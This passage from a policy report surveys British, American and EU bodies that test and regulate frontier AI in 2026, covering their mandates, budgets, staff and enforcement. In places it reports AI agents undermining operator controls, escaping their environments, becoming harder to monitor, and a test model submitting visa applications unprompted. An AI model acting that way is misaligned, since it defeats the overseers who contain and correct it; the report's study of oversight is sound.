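Without such powers, AISI depends on the companies' consent. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a minister said that AISI gets early access because developers respect it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Mythos tests support this explanation, since Anthropic gave AISI a model that no other government body outside the United States received for safety testing, though Anthropic could have refused. Sunak, who founded the institute, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework",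 but they currently decide whether anyone else may test their models.

A legal right of access would help only if it were well designed. A law requiring testing before a model went on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos, which Anthropic had not released to the public. To cover such a model, the law would have to apply during development, much of which happens in the United States.

Critics have also objected to AISI's shift from "safety" to "security". Say writes in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the renaming in February 2025 followed signs that the government was becoming less interested in AI safety, including its refusal, with the United States, to sign an international agreement on AI. Kyle defended the new name as a better description of AISI's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child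 sexual abuse.

All of those examples were of misuse, but new funding for work on loss of control came later. AISI launched the Alignment Project several months after its name change, and the Budget funded a unit to work on rogue AI agents.

The government plans to regulate AI mainly through existing regulators. In January 2026 DSIT said that these regulators would publish plans for enabling safe AI innovation and report on them every year. The October package gave AISI more money but no new powers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which DSIT introduced in November 2025, would require critical suppliers and IT service providers to meet security standards and report incidents promptly. It is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and water companies from attack, whether or not the attackers use AI. It would not give AISI a right to test frontier models.

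## The US Commerce Department's testing centre

Like AISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) tests frontier models with the consent of the companies that build them. It has far less money and fewer staff than AISI. In 2026 it lost two directors and largely stopped publishing its tests. Most documents from that year use its earlier name, CAISI.

### Place in government and mandate

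CAISI is a unit of NIST. Its mandate comes from a statement that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued in June 2025, not from a law, so he or a successor could change it without Congress's approval.

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce statement, the centre writes security guidelines and helps companies develop voluntary standards. It also makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of AI abilities that may threaten national security, especially those related to cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Much of its mandate concerns other countries. It assesses what foreign models can do and how widely people use them, and checks adversaries' models for backdoors, which are hidden features that let an outsider control or spy on a system.

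The words "voluntary" and "unclassified" limit this work. A company may refuse a test or ignore a standard. Unclassified results are easier to publish, but testing whether a model could help build a weapon may require secret information about the weapon. Under the statement, the centre is therefore to develop tests with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies.

The centre works on loss of control as well as the misuse risks named in its mandate. In October 2026 it issued ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they cover cases in which AI agents, without instruction, undermine controls set by their operators. Under the practices, a company should, for example, confirm that it has contained the agents before letting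 them resume work, and should notify the government. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026).

### Agreements and publications

OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden administration, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article from June 2026. In May the centre announced that it would also work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

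NIST also lists a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration on evaluating AI when federal agencies buy it. The centre has a memorandum with AISI on sharing research and tests. The two bodies jointly tested a model before its release, when both still had "safety" in their names, and ran another joint exercise in 2026.

The model assessments that NIST lists from the centre's time as CAISI are all of Chinese models. The first covered several DeepSeek models, and later ones covered DeepSeek V4 Pro and then Z.ai's GLM-5.2. All are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the centre can test them and publish its findings without a company's permission.

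In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, it judged the model about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The centre compares models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has even odds of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, so it solves the task about 91% of the time.

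The centre also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. GLM-5.2 appeared harder to trick or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, but this offers limited protection because, as CAISI (2026) warned, people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

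### The changes of 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April and left after four days. The explanations for his departure come from unnamed officials. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House forced Burns out after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials blamed his departure on the administration's feud with the company.

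Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced Burns within weeks. Around the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to a senior Commerce official cited by the news site The Information in a report summarised by Reuters. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. If this account is right, the White House was helping to run the centre well before the later disputes.

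In May the Commerce Department took the announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI. Removing the announcement does not cancel the agreements, and neither outlet reported that any company had withdrawn.

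President Trump then signed the order. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The White House spokeswoman quoted in the article praised Cairncross but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Hindustan Times also describes evidence that does not depend on anonymous sources, a national security memorandum that the White House published that month. Its section on AI threats mentions security officials but not the centre.

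The centre's publication record is consistent with a halt that had at least one exception. The centre released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, weeks after the reported instruction, and in late November that was still the latest assessment on its NIST page. The exception may have been easier to allow because GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model, but no official has given that reason. AP reported on 8 November, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. AP also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is too broad because the centre issued practices in October.

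Testing continued inside the government, but it seems to have had little effect on decisions. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre played only a peripheral part, according to Transformer. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, and his staff appear to have tested it days before it went offline. Transformer also compared the published safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. The centre may have reported flaws that the companies did not publish.

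Fall resigned in July after three months, and a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed his departure. A department official said the appointment had been temporary from the outset (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). If so, the resignation is weak evidence of a dispute. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and was already considering candidates for the permanent post, but the post was still vacant in November, according to AP.

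The centre had its new name by mid-October, following Trump's September order on the term "super intelligence". NIST's long-standing web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September. The order covers official communications and websites but does not require changes to existing contracts, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The order therefore gave the centre no reason to renegotiate its agreements with companies.

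### Independence or influence

In October a White House official said the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a Reuters report that cited The Information. A month later, two former government officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two reports may describe the same arrangement. Neither shows that the centre has formally left the Commerce Department, and NIST still listed it in late November.

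Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objects to treating model safety as a national security matter, because decisions are then made in secret and concerns such as privacy and civil rights get less attention.

Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Its position inside a standards agency has not helped it so far. The president's chief of staff and the treasury secretary were among those who shaped the decision on Mythos and Fable, while the centre's director had only a marginal role. Staff who report to Kratsios and Cairncross might get their results to such people sooner. Kratsios also told a House committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would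 benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The events of 2026 give more support to the critics. If the unnamed officials are right, White House staff had already removed one director, taken down an announcement and stopped most of the reports before the new arrangement began. Any budget increase would be hard to attribute to that arrangement, because the administration had asked for more money months earlier and only Congress can grant it. However, closeness to a head of government need not silence a testing body, since AISI moved closer to the British prime minister in the same year and kept publishing test results. For the American centre, much depends on whether its staff may publish findings that embarrass the administration or a company.

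### Staff and annual money

NIST's budget gives staff numbers only for its AI work as a whole, not for the centre. The best available guide is Transformer's statement that AISI has more than three times as many staff as the centre. If that comparison counts only AISI's roughly 100 technical staff, the centre has about 30 people. It could have somewhat more if the comparison also counts AISI's policy and operations teams.

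The centre's budget allows a rough check on its staff numbers. NIST's plans for expanding the centre give a salary of $143,913 for many of the scientific posts, and benefits add about 37%, for a total of around $197,000. At that rate, the centre's $11.0 million would pay for about 56 people if it spent nothing on equipment, contracts or computing. The planned expansion would spend about $16.1 million on 25 full-time-equivalent staff and everything they need, and at that ratio the existing centre would have 17 staff. An estimate of 30 falls between these results, so the entry is "about 30, estimated". The number may since have fallen, because AP reports departures.

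Recruitment is difficult even when funding is available. Kratsios told the committee that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and he wants them to work in government for limited "tours of duty". The highest salary in the expansion plan is $169,279.

Published figures for the centre's annual funding range from $10 million to about $15 million. FedScoop reports $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, and AP also uses $10 million. Transformer's figure of about $15 million includes half of a $10 million loan that the centre is spreading over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Because the loan is not an appropriation, the entry uses NIST's own figure of $11.0 million for fiscal 2026 and notes the loan beside it.

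Transformer puts the funding of Britain's AISI at almost six times the American centre's, while AP puts it at about eight times. The ratios differ because Transformer includes the loan in the American figure and AP does not. Both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

### The request for fiscal 2027

The administration asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to about $27 million in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. This was the only programme increase in a request that would have cut NIST's total budget by more than half. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems, and the other $5 million for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models.

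In June, Gates and Szakal gave the proposed total as $28 million. The difference from the formal request's $27 million probably comes from inflation. The request would raise the budget for all of NIST's AI work by $17.0 million, including $0.9 million to cover higher costs across that work, and adding the full increase to the centre's $11.0 million gives $28.0 million. The $27 million is the better figure for the centre because the request states it directly.

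The request for extra money conflicts with the reported halt on publication. NIST planned to judge the expansion by how many test reports the centre published, with a target for fiscal 2027 of eight if it received the extra money and four if it did not. If the halt lasted through the year, the centre would miss either target, however many models it tested in private.

By mid-June, House appropriators had proposed $725.4 million for NIST's laboratory programmes, slightly less than the $729.2 million the administration requested and $118.5 million less than Congress had voted for fiscal 2026. That total does not show how much the centre would get. The Senate had not yet written its version. In November, more than a month into the new fiscal year, AP still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year. This report therefore does not count the request.

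### The bills in Congress

Two proposals from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would establish the centre in law. The narrower one, H.R. 9363, would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2032, rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

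Obernolte considered $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million a year, but withdrew it. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported an increase but did not want the sum to endanger the bill. Transformer reports that House rules also prevented the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. In July Obernolte cited the "loss of control at OpenAI" and the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that the centre's work had become more urgent.

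The $100 million also appears in a wider AI bill that Obernolte drafted with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. The bill would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license private organisations to audit frontier models. Developers would need a licensed auditor, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats objected to how broad that provision was, so the bill was unlikely to pass.

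By late November, Congress had still not passed the bill. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, gives the proposed funding as $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. Obernolte hoped to get the bill through the House before 3 January 2027, when a new Congress began with a Democratic majority in the House. Bills that have not become law by then lapse and have to be reintroduced.

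| Annual sum | Kind of figure | How far it had got | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11.0 million | Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Enacted | Narrow count |
| $27 million | Fiscal 2027 request | House appropriators had proposed a total for NIST by June | Neither count |
| $20 million, 2027–2032 | Authorisation in H.R. 9363 | Approved by a House committee in June | Neither count |
| $100 million, 2027–2029 | Authorisation in the wider AI bill | Not passed by late November | Neither count |

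Counting the bill's $100 million as the centre's budget would make the centre look nine times its real size and larger than AISI. Adding up the years could inflate the figure to $300 million. Even if the bill became law, the centre would receive none of this money until Congress appropriated it, and Congress could appropriate far less. Whatever the sum, a law would make the centre harder for a later administration to abolish.

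## Other US federal and state programmes

The United States also has programmes outside the Commerce Department's centre. Its security agencies received their own task of testing frontier models in June 2026. There is also a White House task force, a new unit at the Justice Department, and state authorities that enforce laws on frontier developers. Few of these have a known budget, so including them adds almost nothing to the American total in dollars.

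### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It puts three bodies in charge of a new testing programme: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence agency; and CISA, which defends civilian networks. NIST, the parent body of the Commerce Department's centre, has only a consulting role.

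The three had 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One was a classified benchmark of how good a model is at cyberattacks. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, designates a model that scores above a certain threshold as a "covered frontier model". The benchmark tests only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be "covered".

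The other task was a voluntary framework for companies. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described the access as coming up to 30 days before release, but the order's wording may allow earlier access. If a model went to selected partners but not to the public, as Mythos did, the government would have its 30 days before those partners received it.

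The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models, but companies cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking (Breaking Defense, 2026). The same article quoted Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who objected that being labelled a covered model "isn't voluntary at all". Companies cannot refuse the label, but the order attaches no duties to it, and the NSA would still need a company's cooperation to test a model that nobody outside the company can use.

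*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) gives a better reason to doubt that the programme is voluntary. It argues that companies probably cooperate because they would lose more by resisting. While agencies were still designing the framework, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. That power comes from export law, not the testing programme, but a company deciding whether to hand over its next model would have reason to consider it.

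The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final. It did not release the document, the measures used in testing or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). De Mooy accepts that the tests themselves may need to be secret but wants the government to publish the threshold that triggers a review, as it has long done for encryption, where exporters could look up the key length at which controls applied.

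The order gives no budget or staff number for this work, so agencies must do it with whatever money Congress has given them. It also directs the White House budget office to check whether existing grant programmes have money for research on detecting software flaws with AI. Any resulting grants would come out of those programmes' budgets, so adding them to the budgets would count the money twice.

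A separate section of the order created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and get patches to the organisations that need them. It is meant to defend against attackers who use AI, and is more like Britain's planned vulnerability centre than AISI.

The NSA's programme overlaps with that of the Commerce Department's centre. According to the Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, some officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. OpenAI lobbied the administration to preserve the centre's power. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, worried instead that an overzealous testing process could slow the release of new models, whoever ran it. Any centre staff who now run tests for the security agencies should be counted only once, under the centre.

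### The national security memorandum

Trump also issued a memorandum on AI in national security that June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of it is about getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI faster. For example, it orders them to buy the newest models from several suppliers, train their staff and plan for more computing power.

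A few of its provisions concern risk. The NSA's AI Security Center, working with the defence and energy departments and the director of national intelligence, had 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. These could include help with vetting employees, protection against "distillation attacks" (in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs), and joint exercises in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. The NSA and the intelligence director also had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security.

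In the memorandum, "AI security" means only the protection of AI systems against theft, tampering and disruption. A centre that does this work well reduces misuse risk by keeping dangerous models from enemies, but it need not study how a model would behave when its owner uses it.

The memorandum comes closer to addressing loss-of-control risk in a passage on research. Agencies must prioritise technologies that make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, where "controllability" means being able to monitor and correct a system. But the research is meant to serve the agencies' own missions. Work on making a drone obey its operator would satisfy the requirement, though it might have little bearing on a frontier model that deceives the company training it.

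Like the executive order, the memorandum includes no sums or staff numbers. It calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the range cannot count as an existing programme until someone funds and opens it. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which may contain work on risk.

### Energy, defence research and science

The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons, so it has expertise that few testing bodies can match. Its main assignment in the memorandum is to develop ways to apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in research. Because the mission's budget is for using AI, it would be a poor guide to the department's spending on AI risk. The department's share in the partnerships with companies is more relevant, but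 the memorandum lists no separate sum for it.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) have both funded relevant work, though neither June document mentions either agency by name. In October 2023 the NSF announced $10.9 million for the first grants of its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, with the charity Open Philanthropy as a partner. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws, offered $29.5 million in prizes and ended in August 2025.

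Neither figure can be used as an annual budget for 2026. DARPA's contest is over, and this report counts only programmes that are still operating. The NSF's grants covered several years and involved a private funder, so comparing them with NIST's appropriation would require a yearly breakdown and the public share.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. A month earlier, he had said he would create an AI force modelled on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). Unlike the Space Force, which is a military branch with its own personnel and budget, the Super Intelligence Force is a committee of officials who already have other jobs.

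Jay Clayton, the chair, is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in the technology industry. His three vice chairs each run an agency or a large part of one: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Department of War and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth are members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

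The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started its 120-day reporting period, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027, slightly later than if the period had started with the announcement. It is to cover AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

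At the same meeting the Force commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The first two subjects are mainly about misuse, but the third suggests that the study will also cover loss of control.

Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that late notification "will not be tolerated", but it is unclear what they could do about it. Participants at the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

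The charter, as described in the press, does not rule out stronger powers later. Hindustan Times reported that the Force would examine whether companies should have a legal duty to notify the government of breaches. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, described recommendations for strengthening the federal response "under existing authorities". The two accounts are compatible, since a task force can study a new legal duty while using agencies' existing powers. Only Congress could create such a general duty.

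The Force passes three of the four tests for inclusion because a government set it up, its task includes risk from advanced AI, and it is operating. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, but a body can qualify even if risk is not its only concern. It fails the test on staff and money because no budget or staff of its own has been announced, and its working groups belong to officials whose agencies already pay them. This report therefore leaves it out of both counts, but a budget line or a small permanent secretariat would be enough to include it.

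The count excludes the Force, but because the vice president sits on it, it may influence policy more than a testing centre of about 30 people. Its influence depends on Trump's continuing interest, though, and Lori Trahan, the congresswoman working on the wider AI bill, complained that it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, a law enforcement unit, on 5 November. Its task is to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Two officials who report to the attorney general lead it. It would fit in the broad count if the department gave it prosecutors or money. It is separate from the Force and should not share an entry with it.

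### The White House Accord

The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September promised to set up internal controls on their models, create internal monitoring teams, work with outside auditors and form an independent committee to oversee the teams (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*, 2026). At a meeting on 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. Each company aims to have a committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

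The companies therefore choose and pay the people who check them. Clayton and Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on the accord, but the announced milestones include no government inspection. The accord is voluntary and not a public programme, so what companies spend on it belongs in neither count.

### State authorities

Unlike the Commerce Department's centre and the NSA's programme, California and New York have laws that frontier developers must obey. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

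The Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. Receiving reports about AI is a small addition to its work, so the broad count could include only the money or staff assigned to those reports.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office for frontier developers inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office could be included in the narrow count because it deals only with developers of advanced models. In December 2026 it is at most preparing to start, and it qualifies only if it already has staff or funding.

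Both laws create duties and powers, but the money to enforce them has to come through the state budgets. This report therefore adds nothing for either state to the US total. The laws matter because they give the states power to demand reports that companies might not otherwise provide.

### Secret work and general AI spending

The American government publishes overall totals for intelligence spending but not the NSA's budget, so outsiders cannot tell how much the agency spends on testing frontier models. The table lists the programme's size as unknown because it might employ a handful of analysts or several hundred. Counting it as zero would understate American spending. AISI's funding looks several times larger than America's only because the comparison uses the Commerce Department's centre alone, and even a modest NSA team would narrow the gap.

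| Programme | Money or staff | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| NSA-led testing of frontier models | None named in the executive order | Broad count, size unknown |
| Treasury's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | None named in the executive order | Broad count, size unknown |
| Super Intelligence Force | None announced | Neither count |
| Justice Department task force | None announced | Neither count |
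| California's incident reporting | No separate sum here | Broad count, if it has assigned staff or money |
| New York's frontier office | No separate sum here | Narrow count, once it is operating |

The NSA's programme would move to the narrow count if the agency confirmed that it had a team working only on this. For now the public documents describe tasks shared among existing agencies.

Counting general AI spending as safety spending is the opposite error, and it can involve much larger sums. A total of every federal programme with "AI" and "security" in its description would include computing centres for the intelligence agencies and chatbots bought for soldiers. The word "dedicated" can also mislead. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee in June 2026 would set up a "dedicated analytical cell" in the Pentagon to follow the progress of China and other adversaries towards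 artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The cell would study who is ahead rather than whether the systems are safe.

Counting proposed agencies can also overstate the number of existing programmes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public from it. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed an independent AI safety agency. Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". No AI-specific law currently gives an American official that power. With a Democratic Congress and a Republican president from January, the law firm considers the scope and timing of any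 legislation uncertain.

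## The European Union and its member states

The European Commission's AI Office can order a company to hand over a model, whereas AISI and the American testing centre can only ask. But by December 2026 the office was known to have used only its mildest powers, and its unit for frontier models had about 40 people. Most national AI authorities in the European Union regulate ordinary AI products and have little to do with frontier models.

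### From information request to fine

The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. All makers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Those whose models may pose "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers, must also address those risks. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and risks to fundamental rights.

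Companies do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have a longer grace period, with enforcement beginning in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The first step is normally a request for information. *Article 91* of the AI Act allows the Commission to demand the documents that a company has to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the request is sent.

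If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, even if the company's paperwork is complete. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the office to demand access through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model, or by other means, including the source code.

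The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a procedural law of July 2026, sets out what that access can include. The Commission may ask for the model's weights (the numbers set during training), for access to the machines that run it, and for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging of the tests. A company that could see the test questions might train its model to do well on them.

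The Commission may appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence. That could rule out some of the best-qualified people, since many specialists in testing frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses risks a fine. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a case for a fine, provided there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears at first sight to have broken the law.

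Before it fines a company, the Commission opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. The 7% ceiling that some articles mention applies to uses of AI that the Act bans outright.

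The Commission can skip some steps. For example, it could fine a company for giving false answers to a first request without evaluating the company's model.

### Enforcement by December 2026

The office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents companies that have to answer such requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of the 29th.

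Most of these requests seem not to have concerned the summer's hacking incidents, although press reports linked the two. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other concerned transparency and copyright, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Counting all the requests would therefore exaggerate the office's work on dangerous models.

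In September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for the companies to get their advanced models under control. He also raised the possibility of recalling models, which the Commission had not done before in connection with particular incidents (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these are ready, the office may have to rely on outside experts or the companies' systems for its most sensitive tests.

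The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became public in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports, based on a Euronews article, that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily but the office found these insufficient. The requests covered, among other subjects, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

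On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). If so, some incidents will go unreported even if companies face fines, because they cannot report what they do not know about. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

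All this was not yet a formal investigation, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and other outlets called it an investigation. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The office had not announced any model evaluation, any order to change or withdraw a model, or any fine.

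Any formal case will have to settle whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model's release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but argues that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On this view, where the damage occurred is crucial, which may be why the Commission asked which incidents had happened in Europe.

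Bloomberg's sources also argued that the escapes could show a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. KultureGeek points out that the Act requires makers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. This argument would not depend on where an escaped agent ended up. The exemption would still be an obstacle, and the companies could reply that a duty attached to models on the market does not extend to a model that only the company can use.

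The Commission also has political reasons for caution. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and the first two companies in line for proceedings are American. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), summarising New York Times reporting from September, describes commissioners as undecided about stepping up regulation, partly because of the harm to Europe if other countries did not follow.

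### How many people work on frontier models

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, and most of them do not work on the dangers of advanced AI. It has units for robotics research, AI in health and "societal good", among others (European Commission, *European AI Office*). Part of its job is to get European companies to use more AI. Counting all its staff as safety staff would make its safety work look more than three times as large as it is.

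| Staff | What the figure covers | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 140 | The whole office | Neither count |
| 71 | The AI safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit | Broad count |
| More than 40 | The AI safety unit alone, already inside the 71 | Narrow count |
| About 40 more | Posts expected across the two units during 2027 | Neither count until people fill them |

The first and third figures come from Virkkunen's written answer to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in the summer in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office's web page still listed "more than 125" in May, the same number as the year before, so that figure was probably out of date.

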